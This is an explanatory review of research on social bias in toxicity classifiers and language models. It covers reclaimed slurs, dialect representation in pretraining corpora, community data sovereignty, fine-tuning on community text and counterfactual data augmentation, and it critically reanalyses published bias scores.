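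Replies to hate speech resemble arguments on social media more closely than encyclopedia prose does. *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya, 2022) used such replies to correct a classifier that detects prejudice, which is a related but different task from detecting toxicity. The classifier had labeled "Quran is a holy book" as religious bias and a remark about black holes as racial bias.

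The researchers added 7,219 replies from two existing collections, 4,996 of them about Muslims and only 352 about Black people. AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.86 on comments about Black people, from 0.47 to 0.91 on comments about Jewish people, and from 0.82 to 0.96 on comments about Muslims. The F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of cases it finds, rose from 0.64 to 0.86.

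These gains are much larger than Jigsaw's, but it's hard to tell what caused them. The original dataset had only 5,409 comments, and 80% of them were prejudiced. The share was also 80% among comments about Black people, so the formula would add nothing for that group. Even for Muslims, at 87%, it would add only about 110 replies. The groups' shares were fairly close to that of the whole dataset, which was short of neutral examples. Adding the replies cut the overall prejudiced share to about 34%. Neutral text on any subject might have produced much of the same improvement, but Sahoo and colleagues didn't test this. The size of each group's gain also had little relation to the number of replies about that group.

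Replies to hate speech can work as training data for a classifier, but this experiment doesn't show that they work better than other harmless text.

### Current moderation systems

Outside audits show that the original problem is still common, but not how much worse it would be without rebalancing. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services on ToxiGen statements, many of which express prejudice without slurs. Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. It wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts in a collection of short, explicit social media posts. A separate Google service labeled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people toxic, although half were harmless.

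The newest systems are language models that apply a written policy to each post. In Chance and Chang's test of reclaimed slurs, the models' agreement with community members ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

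Developers can try to correct such a system by rewriting its policy instead of its training data. Chance and Chang changed the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma so that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's average estimate that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model had mostly become more lenient toward both and was no better at telling them apart. Several of these moderation models learned from labeled examples, to which their developers could apply Jigsaw's method. Neither audit altered any training data, so the audits give no evidence on whether this would help.

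### Why the result may not carry over to models that write text

The formula depends on labels. In a classifier's data, toxicity has a single overall rate, and a developer can match each term's rate to it. A language model in pretraining learns thousands of associations, such as between "gay" and "sinful", "gay" and "proud", or "gay" and "Paris", each with its own background rate. An amount of text that neutralizes one association could barely change another or overcorrect it. The developer first has to decide which associations are faults, which can't be done by counting toxic comments.

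A classifier can learn from an added passage that the word "gay" is a poor clue to toxicity, even if it ignores the passage's subject and style. A language model has to predict the passage itself, so 3,200 encyclopedia extracts about gay people teach it how encyclopedias write about them. That may have little effect on how it continues an angry forum post. Even Jigsaw's classifier improved mainly on comments of the length that had the most new examples.

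Applying the formula to a pretraining corpus would mean adding enough supportive text to offset all the hostile mentions in it, and for some groups that much text may not exist.

A language model also needs a different test of success than Jigsaw's classifier did. Jigsaw needed harmless sentences to score below toxic ones, and a classifier can do that while still giving harmless sentences about gay people higher toxicity scores than other harmless sentences. In a language model, a similar leftover association could appear in the output whenever a prompt triggered it. The developer therefore has to examine the text the model generates and the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and can't infer either from a classifier's error rates.

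## Choosing whose text to add

Counting hostile and harmless mentions of a group can show how much text about it is missing, but not which text would fill the gap well. The developer still has to decide who should write the added text, where to find it and what permission to get.

### Text about a group and text by its members

Text about a group is easier to find than text by its members because newspapers and encyclopedias publish so much of it. But outsiders often write about a group mainly when there is a controversy or problem to report. Media Cloud's *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* describes a program that learned to label news stories by subject from New York Times articles published between 1987 and 2007. The program often applied one label, "blacks", to stories about racism in general, not just to stories about Black Americans. A language model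 trained on the same articles could learn to associate Black people with racism more than with work, family or anything else.

In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar problem in text about LGBTQ+ people. They collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and tested how well models trained on 25 different corpora predicted them. The models that predicted the slang better tended to score worse on WinoQueer, the test of anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes, but the correlation was weak (0.34, with a confidence interval that just included zero). The researchers suspected that corpora with more queer content also contained more hostile text and more text by outsiders.

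To check this, they further trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on their own sentences. Its bias score fell for every group in WinoQueer, and it predicted the slang better. The result fits their explanation, but they didn't train a second model on outsiders' sentences for comparison. They had also chosen the sentences for being harmless, regardless of who wrote them. When volunteers and the lead annotator judged whether a writer belonged to the group, their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experiment therefore supports adding harmless text in a community's own vocabulary, but provides little evidence about whether members have to write it.

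### Which members

Members of a group often disagree about the same sentence. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label 300 posts, each containing a slur that some members of the annotator's community have reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement ranged from 0.06 for the slur against Black people to 0.21 for the slur against women. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one recognized a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. The annotators disagreed this much even though they all came from professional networks in AI.

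Disagreement among reviewers is a particular problem for language models. A classifier's training data can record that four of six annotators found a post acceptable, but a pretraining corpus either includes a sentence or doesn't. A rule such as "keep what most reviewers accept" therefore removes the minority's view completely.

A sample can also miss whole subgroups. All the models Veloso and colleagues tested were worse at predicting nonbinary and drag slang than other queer slang, and worse at slang from Black and Latine communities than at slang with no specified ethnic origin. A developer who collects "queer text" without checking where it comes from could easily get more of the text models already handle best. Setting a minimum amount of text for each subgroup would help, though someone would still have to decide which subgroups to include.

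### Platform and dialect

*Data Caricatures* shows why more text in a group's dialect may still misrepresent the group. The researchers searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American Language, which other researchers call African American English. They counted the documents for which a statistical model gave this dialect as the most likely label.

| Corpus | Documents labeled African American Language |
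|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

Automated estimates of how much African American Language C4 contains are probably too high. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the C4 texts that a statistical model had labeled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts the model had rated 50–60% likely to contain it, and in only 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. A developer who used the model to gather more of the dialect, and trusted its most confident results, would mostly collect texts that don't contain it.

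The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts containing African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human. The rest included forum posts and corporate social media accounts that imitated the dialect, with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the C4 documents labeled as African American Language shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are an authentic part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot in the style of rap lyrics.

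The annotators also judged 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a language model to generate, and said that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. These judgments are much less reliable than those about whether a native speaker had written the text, on which agreement was 0.62. Agreement was 0.19 on appropriateness and slightly below chance on stereotypes.

Giving existing examples more weight worked for Jigsaw's classifier, but here it would amplify the imitations as much as the authentic text. Filtering doesn't solve this either. Of 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. C4's word list also changed the grammar of the text that remained. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the dialect feature researchers detected most often before filtering, but it was far less common afterward.

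Most of the filters treated transcribed conversation better than tweets or lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online, so a developer who wants everyday speech may have to record it. Other sources have limits too. More than half of the raw material for Veloso and colleagues' collection came from Reddit, whose users aren't typical of LGBTQ+ people, and every sentence was between 4 and 30 words long. The tweets and news articles that Felkner and colleagues used for fine-tuning differ in style and purpose.

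A model can understand a dialect without answering in it. *Data Caricatures* cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote White Mainstream English. Pretraining on a dialect teaches a model to write it as well as read it, so developers may need later training to control when the model uses the dialect.

### Reclaimed slurs and toxicity filters

Text by members of an underrepresented community often contains words that toxicity filters look for. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a test called QueerReclaimLex to measure how often filters get such text wrong. They took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and selected potentially harmless uses of slurs that Detoxify, an automatic classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur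 in each with a blank to make 109 templates, such as one wishing for "another [slur] coworker", and then filled the blanks with eight different slurs.

Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if written by a member of the targeted group, and if written by an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful from a member and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. Their agreement on posts by members was 0.80, far higher than among Chance and colleagues' annotators. One likely reason is that they worked from a detailed written definition of harm with 11 conditions, so whoever writes such a definition strongly influences what the community appears to think.

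Dorn and colleagues tested Detoxify, Perspective API and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). All five did worst on the 464 posts that clearly sounded like a group member's own words, such as those using "us" for the group. The published figures imply that only about 15 of these posts were harmful. GPT-3.5 caught 14 of them but flagged more than half of the harmless posts. Perspective API flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless posts and missed eight of the harmful ones. Telling the language models that the writer belonged to the group, and giving them worked examples, never raised the F1 score on these posts above 0.24.

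The language models also relied heavily on which slur was used. Without information about the writer, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments.

These models are old, and their error rates are higher than they would be on everyday text because Detoxify had helped choose the posts. But newer models also perform poorly. In Chance and Chang's audit, a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

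A developer who runs newly collected text through the usual toxicity filter will therefore lose some of it. The filter used to build the Dolma corpus flagged 7.8% of Veloso and colleagues' harmless sentences, and the HateBERT classifier flagged 31.2%. At HateBERT's rate, only about 2,200 of the 3,200 passages that Jigsaw would have needed for "gay" would remain. The loss wouldn't be random, because the flagged sentences included drag expressions such as "throw shade", which Black and Latine communities have long used.

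Dorn and colleagues suggest adding community members' language to training data to break the link between slurs and toxicity. An unchanged filter would discard many of the examples this requires. It is safer to use the filter only to sort the text, and have people from the relevant subgroup read what it flags before anything is deleted.

### Permission and ownership

Some communities want their text in AI systems. In December 2023, the New York Amsterdam News, a Black newspaper founded in 1909, licensed its content exclusively to the startup Latimer, according to Rolling Out's *Latimer signs exclusive content agreement with ‘New York Amsterdam News’* (2023). The newspaper's publisher, Elinor Tatum, told WNYC Studios that the decision was "a no-brainer" because her community is so often misrepresented.

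Latimer's founder, John Pasmore, told Digiday that he had not seen any other company treat racial bias in language models as a technical problem. Latimer built on OpenAI's model and drew on books and newspapers by Black writers through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval can correct a historical error in an answer, but it leaves the model's associations unchanged, so Latimer's product is not a good test of rebalancing training data.

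Other communities want control over how anyone uses their language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organization in New Zealand, built a Māori speech recognition system that is 92% accurate, according to Telkom University (2026). The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on recordings that people contributed with full consent, and that the contributors keep ownership. Even with this requirement, its app collected over 300 hours of recordings in ten days, according to ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

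A company that wants to add Māori text to a general-purpose model can't assume that Māori people will see this as a favor. Te Hiku Media's license prohibits uses such as discrimination and surveillance, and it specifically bans using one of the organization's tools, Kaituhi, to build Māori datasets or language models. In the license, the organization says it refuses open access because this would mean that "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media also refers to its criticism of OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, which it describes as a case of colonization.

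Individual consent may not be enough. Shedlock, interviewed by The Spinoff, argues that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective because many people hold it. Taiuru, a Māori scholar, objects that discussions of data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of ownership, and proposes five new licenses based on Te Hiku's. One organization's signature therefore doesn't mean that the whole community agrees.

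Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., used a large company's resources while keeping community control of the data. Its researchers worked with Google to collect 600 hours of African American English from people in 32 states. Howard says this was partly because existing speech datasets contained too little natural speech. In *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Google's Heldreth (2023) says that the university keeps ownership of the data and decides on licensing. Howard first offered the data only to researchers at historically Black institutions. Like Te Hiku's recordings, this dataset is for speech recognition, so it offers a model for obtaining permission but no evidence about stereotypes in text.

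Selecting text written by community members can also expose them. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that detects reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish by first estimating, from a person's tweets and profile, how likely that person is to be LGBTQ+. The system performed only about as well as a standard model that made no such estimate. A list of those estimates would be dangerous for people who haven't come out, whether the estimates were right or wrong.

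Removing names gives writers limited protection, because anyone can search for an exact sentence online. Veloso and colleagues also excluded private and invitation-only forums and kept 121 sentences that might be harmful out of the public dataset. Inviting people to submit text, as Project Respect did, avoids guessing who belongs to a group, but it attracts people who are already comfortable being identified with that group.

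### Affirming text or ordinary speech

Project Respect asked for positive statements. A developer could instead take a community's ordinary speech, including its complaints, jokes and arguments.

Measured by word counts, affirming text reduces bias more than ordinary text by members of the group. In the first section's invented example, adding 1,000 sentences without the word "sinful" cut the ratio linking that word to the group from 20 to 10. If the developer instead adds 1,000 ordinary sentences by members, and 15 of them recall someone calling the writer sinful, the ratio falls only to about 17.

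But those 15 sentences also show who uses the word and how it feels to hear it. Training only on statements of pride does little to prepare a model for a user who describes being insulted at work. Such statements also give a narrow, if flattering, picture of gay people, because they are mostly about being gay. If the developer leaves out members who criticize their own community, the added text falsely suggests that the community is unanimous.

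Neither Veloso and colleagues nor Project Respect compared ordinary speech with affirming text, so the choice rests on these arguments. Ordinary speech seems the better default because it covers more of what people will ask a model to understand. It still needs screening, because Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged some community members' posts harmful. They did so most often when the writer used a slur against someone else, and never when the writer was recalling someone's past use of one. A developer can remove posts that attack others, keep those that recall such incidents, and add affirming text if a particular stereotype persists.

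## Fine-tuning language models on text from the community

The most direct tests of whether a community's own text reduces bias have focused on stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. In a 2022 pilot and a much larger 2023 study, one team fine-tuned language models on tweets, as a proxy for the community's own speech, and on news articles about LGBTQ+ subjects, then compared the results.

### The pilot with BERT

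In *Towards WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and two of SpanBERT, a variant trained to fill in longer gaps in text. They trained one copy of each model on 2.9 million tweets and another on 90,495 news articles. One of their test pairs was "James held hands with her" and "James held hands with him". The score was the percentage of pairs in which the model rated the straight version as more likely, so the pilot mostly measured whether a model treats couples as straight by default.

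| Model | Original | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 73.77 | 57.32 | 55.33 |
| BERT large | 76.33 | 70.30 | 71.76 |
| SpanBERT base | 46.00 | 50.61 | 49.64 |
| SpanBERT large | 48.37 | 56.28 | 44.04 |

The researchers predicted that tweets would work better than news. The two worked about equally well for BERT, with tweets slightly ahead in the smaller model and news slightly ahead in the larger one. SpanBERT initially showed no preference for straight couples, but the larger version did after fine-tuning on news articles. The researchers took this as a sign that mainstream coverage uses more homophobic language than queer people on Twitter do, though a result from one model is weak evidence for that.

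They also checked whether the models could still tell what a pronoun refers to. The largest drop was 1.8 F1 points, in BERT base after training on tweets. In most cases, the gap between the models' accuracy on "she" and on "he" widened slightly, though they had hoped that queer text would also narrow it.

### A test built from a survey

For the 2023 study, Felkner and colleagues replaced the couples with stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported. They asked 295 English-speaking adults which stereotypes had harmed them and condensed the answers into 182 phrases, such as "just a porn category". They then combined these phrases with 11 sentence templates, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and the terms for nine identity groups. They paired each sentence with a copy that replaced the identity term with "straight", "heterosexual", "cis" or "cisgender", which produced 45,540 pairs.

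That number makes the test look broader than it is. The average phrase appears in about 250 pairs, so a model that changed its response to only ten phrases could move its score by more than five points. Most respondents were American. Older people were underrepresented, as were Black, Hispanic and Native American people.

Before fine-tuning, all 20 models tested scored above 50, with an average of 66.5. The average was highest for stereotypes about asexual people (75.9) and lowest for those that used the word "queer" (60.0).

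### The two training sets

To collect tweets, the researchers searched for the official numbers of bills that would limit transgender people's rights, hashtags opposing such bills, such as #DontSayGay, and hashtags for events such as #lesbianvisibilityday. They randomly sampled tweets from each day between January 2015 and September 2022, for a total of 4.3 million. In the pilot, they kept most sexually explicit hashtags because filtering them out can silence queer people, and dropped only those that seemed to be advertising.

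The 118,894 news articles came from a search for the same bill numbers and for general terms such as "gay", "lesbian" and "trans". Each set contained about 4.1 million sentences, so the number of sentences is unlikely to explain any difference in results.

The team fine-tuned 16 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, for one pass through each set. They kept each tweet whole but split the articles into single sentences, so no training example showed how one sentence in an article led to the next.

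### What happened to the scores

After publication, Felkner and colleagues found a bug in their evaluation code and corrected the scores, but their general findings did not change. The table shows some of the corrected results. BLOOM and OPT, like GPT-2, are autoregressive models.

| Model | Original | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased | 74.49 | 45.71 | 41.05 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.09 | 57.19 | 58.45 |
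| BART-base | 79.83 | 71.99 | 70.31 |
| GPT-2 | 68.27 | 49.82 | 45.11 |
| GPT-2 XL | 66.15 | 65.33 | 36.73 |
| BLOOM-560m | 65.08 | 73.89 | 42.45 |
| OPT-350m | 57.02 | 44.53 | 44.82 |
| Average of all 16 | 66.49 | 57.22 | 49.52 |

The score fell by an average of 9.3 points after fine-tuning on news and 17.0 points after fine-tuning on tweets. (The corrected paper gives 10.28 and 17.98 because of a subtraction error in the row for OPT-350m.) The average fall with tweets was larger for the five autoregressive models (20.9 points) than for the nine masked models (15.7 points).

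The average score after training on tweets, 49.52, is close to neutral because scores above and below 50 offset each other. Eight of the 16 models scored below 50, including all five autoregressive ones. These eight had become more likely to attach the stereotypes to straight and cisgender people than to LGBTQ+ people. A fairer summary is the average distance from 50, which was 16.5 points before fine-tuning, 9.2 after training on news and 7.5 after training on tweets. By this measure, both kinds of text helped, and the advantage of tweets over news is less than two points, compared with nearly eight when using the average scores.

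The advantage was also uneven across models. Nearly half of the difference in average scores came from GPT-2 XL and BLOOM-560m. Fine-tuning on news barely changed GPT-2 XL's score and made BLOOM-560m's worse, while fine-tuning on tweets lowered both scores to well below 50.

The benefits varied by identity too. Fine-tuning worked best on stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general and much less well on those about nonbinary and asexual people. News articles raised the average bias score for asexual people, which was already the worst. This may partly be because the search terms for the articles included "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "trans" but not "asexual". The researchers suggest labeling the training text by identity and balancing it, which they had not done.

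### Whether community authorship made the difference

Felkner and colleagues conclude that tweets worked better than news because they contain direct input from the community. This is plausible, but the two training sets differ in other ways. The team selected tweets by hashtag and didn't check who had written them. Allies also use #DontSayGay, and opponents of a campaign can post under its hashtag. The researchers expected some spam and irrelevant tweets. Tweets are also shorter and more informal than news sentences, which makes them more like the test sentences. The team didn't train any model on the same amount of unrelated tweets or unrelated news, so the results don't separate the effect of Twitter's style from the effect of what people wrote there.

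A lower bias score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less likely to repeat a stereotype. In the first section's example, a model gave "sinful" a probability of 0.002 after "LGBTQ people are" and 0.0005 after "Heterosexual people are". Suppose fine-tuning raises the second figure to 0.003 and leaves the first unchanged. The pair would then count as corrected, even though the model would be just as likely as before to call LGBTQ people sinful.

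Text on queer subjects could easily have this effect. Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, point out that words such as "straight" and "cisgender" are probably more common in such text than elsewhere, because mainstream writing seldom names majority identities. Arguments about anti-trans laws, used as fine-tuning data, will therefore contain those words often, sometimes in complaints. Publishing the average probability of the stereotyped sentences before and after training would help settle whether the effect occurs. So would scoring the text the models write, which neither the pilot nor the 2023 study did.

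### Men's and women's text from the same source

A cleaner test of authorship changes only the writers and keeps the platform and amount of text the same. In *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*, Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea (2022) fine-tuned BERT on 50,000 passages by women or 50,000 by men, taken either from blogs or from Reddit. They repeated each run five times with different random samples. The bloggers had given their gender in their profiles, and the Reddit users had mentioned theirs in a comment.

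The researchers then measured how much more closely the model associated men than women with careers rather than family. A score of zero means no difference, and the original BERT scored 0.29.

| Writers | Blogs | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Women | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Women's text left the model with far less bias than men's text from the same site, mostly because men's text made the model more biased. Women's text barely changed the model's original bias score, and women's Reddit text raised it slightly. The best score, 0.20, came from a smaller set of 30,000 blog passages by women.

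The passages were sampled at random, not chosen for discussing gender or praising women, so the experiment also tests the effect of ordinary speech rather than affirming text. The result suggests that ordinary speech by members of a group does little harm and only modest good, at least for this one association. The 50,000 passages are also few compared with the 4 million sentences in the Twitter experiment.

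Garimella and colleagues used the writer's region as a stand-in for race and measured whether BERT associated European American or African American names and terms more with pleasant words. The original score was 0.23. Fine-tuning on web pages from African countries lowered it to 0.14, while fine-tuning on pages from North America raised it to 0.31. The order reversed with text from Reddit, where the score was 0.36 for users from Africa and 0.17 for users from North America. These results provide little evidence about the effect of authorship by the affected group, because most people who live in Africa aren't African American.

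### Larger models

Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, repeated the WinoQueer experiment on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, each more than four times as large as any model fine-tuned in the 2023 experiment. They could no longer get the tweets because Twitter had closed its academic access. Of the 169,298 news links on the original list, 91,805 still worked, which gave them 3.1 million sentences.

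They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here equal to about 0.04% of the model. They also added informal terms to the test, such as "enby" for nonbinary and "ace" for asexual, and scored gender identity and sexual orientation separately.

| Model | Gender identity, before | After | Sexual orientation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
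| Llama 3 8B | 74.83 | 58.83 | 70.45 | 43.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.78 | 44.11 | 79.39 | 44.43 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.86 | 21.07 | 65.20 | 33.83 |

News alone lowered the scores by 16 to 54 points, so scores can fall a lot without text written by members of the community. We can't tell from this experiment whether tweets would have worked better. But the result weakens the idea, based mainly on GPT-2 XL and BLOOM-560m, that journalism is a poor source for autoregressive models.

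It is less clear whether the larger models became fairer. Gemma's score for gender identity moved farther from 50, the neutral score. Its average for sexual orientation fell well below 50, yet one of the sentences it still rated furthest above their straight versions began "everyone hates homosexual people". Mistral's score for "gay" fell from 96.89 to 16.59, but its score for "asexual" fell only from 99.13 to 85.07. Llama's score for "transgender" rose from 80.52 to 84.74.

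Mistral's averages of about 44, seemingly the best in the table, may be misleading. After fine-tuning, it favored neither sentence in about a third of the gender pairs. The original scoring rule counts only pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more likely. If Menke and Hagendorff used the same rule, Mistral favored the stereotyped sentence almost twice as often as its counterpart (44% of the gender pairs versus 23%).

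Menke and Hagendorff also tried soft-prompt tuning, which needs less computation because it trains only ten artificial words placed before the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. With the same news text, this method hardly changed the scores, so text that can shift a model's scores by 50 points with one method may have almost no effect with another.

### German and Dutch

The results were weaker in German. Morch and Braun fine-tuned eight models on articles about queer subjects from *taz*, a left-leaning newspaper, and on 2,208 posts from queer-friendly servers of the social network Mastodon. The posts made up only a small part of the 4.9 million words of training text, so the study mainly tested the effect of sympathetic journalism.

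The researchers measured the effect with two tests. One was a corrected machine translation of WinoQueer. The other consisted of 387 sentence pairs they created from 103 queer German speakers' descriptions of prejudice they had faced. The average score fell by 1.3 points on the translated test and by 9.6 on the one based on speakers' descriptions.

| Test | Average score before | Average distance from 50, before | After |
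|---|---|---|---|
| Translated WinoQueer | 49.3 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| German survey | 56.3 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

Measuring each model's distance from neutral, using the published scores, gives a different result from averaging the scores. On the translated test, fine-tuning left the models almost twice as far from neutral. One English-German model rose from 51.6 to 68.8, and BLOOM-560m fell from 44.8 to 26.3. These changes largely canceled out in the average. On the German survey, the models moved somewhat closer to neutral. German BERT, the most biased of them, went from 83.0 to 70.3.

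The choice of test could reverse the result for a group. The average score for asexual people rose by 10.1 points on the translated pairs and fell by 16.2 on the German pairs from the survey. Morch and Braun suspect that the translated stereotypes don't match the phrases German speakers use, and so fail to reveal what the models have learned. If so, the survey pairs are the better test, though there are far fewer of them and their scores for the rarer identities are unstable.

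Nobody has yet reported a similar correction for Dutch, but *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) provides a baseline, using a test based on a survey of 43 queer Dutch speakers. The average score across models was close to neutral, while scores for transgender and nonbinary people were as high as 97 in some models.

### Religious forums and generated text

Comparable experiments on other groups are rare, and none seems to exist for disability or caste. The nearest one for religion is *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (Wald and Pfahler, 2023), which has the advantage of scoring text the models wrote. Wald and Pfahler wanted to learn about the attitudes of online communities, not to correct a model. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open autoregressive model, on six collections of online discussions, including a Muslim forum and a Christian one. They then gave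 each copy prompts such as "What do you think about Muslims?" and used a program to rate the answers from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Fine-tuning text | Christians | Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| Muslim forum | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| Christian forum | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Cryptocurrency forums | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| Stock-trading forum | −0.059 | −0.066 | 0.007 |

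Text from the Muslim forum cut the gap between the two religions by three-quarters, but it did so by making answers about Christians less positive. Answers about Muslims also became slightly less positive, and their average toxicity rose from 0.035 to 0.061. Cryptocurrency discussions narrowed the gap almost as much, and text from the stock-trading forum nearly closed it by making answers about both religions slightly negative. The smaller gap is therefore not good evidence that Muslims' own writing corrected the model.

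The model trained on the Muslim forum wrote more favorably about Muslims than the model trained on the Christian forum, so who wrote the text probably affected the answers. But neither model wrote as favorably about Muslims as the original model. Forum members complain and argue, and a model trained on their posts learns to do the same, along with learning their view of their own group.

A model trained on a community's text also picks up that community's views of other people. After training on the Muslim forum, the model's answers about gay people were the least positive for any of the 15 groups tested, with their rating falling from 0.221 to 0.081. Training on the Christian forum instead lowered the rating to 0.129. Wald and Pfahler warn that automatic ratings can penalize the word "gay" itself, which makes the absolute scores unreliable. This doesn't readily explain the drop, though,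 since the same program rated the answers before and after training.

*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on tweets by American partisans. The models' text became more favorable to the side whose tweets they were trained on, relative to the other side, but hostility to the other side increased more. Sentences about the other side were almost seven times as likely to be negative as sentences about the side that wrote the tweets.

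## Producing the missing text by swapping, rewriting or commissioning it

The Twitter experiments used about four million sentences, but many groups have written far less online, and some don't want companies to use their writing. A developer can instead alter existing text to mention the group, pay someone to write new text, or have a language model write it.

### Swapping the group words

The cheapest method is counterfactual data augmentation, which turns sentences about one group into sentences about another. It has four steps:

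1. Write a list of matching words, such as "he" and "she" or "brother" and "sister".
2. Search the training text for sentences that contain any of them.
3. Swap each word for its counterpart. Grammar software has to distinguish "her book", which becomes "his book", from "I saw her", which becomes "I saw him".
4. Put the new sentence into the training set.

The one-sided version replaces the original sentence with the new one, while the two-sided version adds the new sentence and keeps the original. Replacing sentences keeps the training set the same size, which makes it easier to compare models trained before and after the change.

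Swapping one group word for another works when the rest of the sentence doesn't depend on the group. For example, "The engineer said she would review the code" is just as believable with "he". Klu and Sethi found that swapping also suits toxicity classifiers. Each swapped copy keeps the label of its original, so the group word doesn't help predict the label.

Language models have no such labels, and swapping copies the insults along with everything else. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 sentences that name a group contain "sinful". If another 1,000 sentences name the majority group and none contain that word, two-sided swapping gives each group 2,000 sentences, including 20 with "sinful". The share falls from 2% to 1% for the first group and rises from zero to 1% for the majority.

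The result is worse when writers rarely use a word for the majority, such as "straight". If only 100 sentences name the majority, each group ends up with 1,100 sentences, and 1.8% of each group's sentences contain "sinful". A model that followed these counts would get a perfect sentence-pair score of 50 but would still link the first group with "sinful" almost as strongly as before.

### False and absurd sentences

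Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, avoided part of this problem by first deleting strongly stereotyped sentences and then swapping words only toward underrepresented groups. They compared two versions of this one-sided swapping on a 50-million-token collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. The plain version swapped words in eligible sentences with a probability of 50%.

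The checked version skipped any sentence with a year or a word such as "president" or "war", because a swap could falsify history. A language model chose the replacement word in 80% of cases, and software picked one at random in the rest. A language model then filtered out results it classified as false or ungrammatical. One person reviewed 100 sentences from each version.

| Attribute | Version | Sentences changed | Reduction in imbalance | Judged correct |
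|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 190,000 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Checked | 80,000 | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,000 | 85% | 23% |
| Age | Checked | 1,300 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,100 | 47% | 6% |
| Religion | Checked | 1,200 | 7% | 46% |

The last column also counts sentences that the software correctly left unchanged, so it isn't the share of new sentences that were usable. The figures are rough because they come from one reviewer and 100 sentences, but the gap between 6% and 77% is far too large to be sampling error.

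The imbalance measure compares each group's share of mentions with an equal share, but doesn't show which group is overrepresented. Male words made up 72% of the gendered words in the original text. Swapping half of them for female words would raise the female share to about 64%, so the plain version may have overshot. The checked version estimated how many swaps it needed.

Gender is the easiest case because English marks it in pronouns, even when it has nothing to do with the subject. Writers usually mention religion or age only when it matters to the sentence. Religious words also don't come in pairs. The researchers' list had 53 words for Christians and 18 for Buddhists, and Hinduism has no equivalent of "Lutheran". The plain version changed a Lutheran credit union to a "satsangi" one, a word for a member of a Hindu devotional group. The checked version changed it to a Jewish one, which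 is grammatical but still false.

Some swaps were harmful as well as odd. One news sentence was about a teacher who had reportedly lost her job at a Catholic school after naming her female partner in an obituary. The checked version changed the school to a Hindu one, so a method meant to improve the representation of a minority religion produced a false accusation against it.

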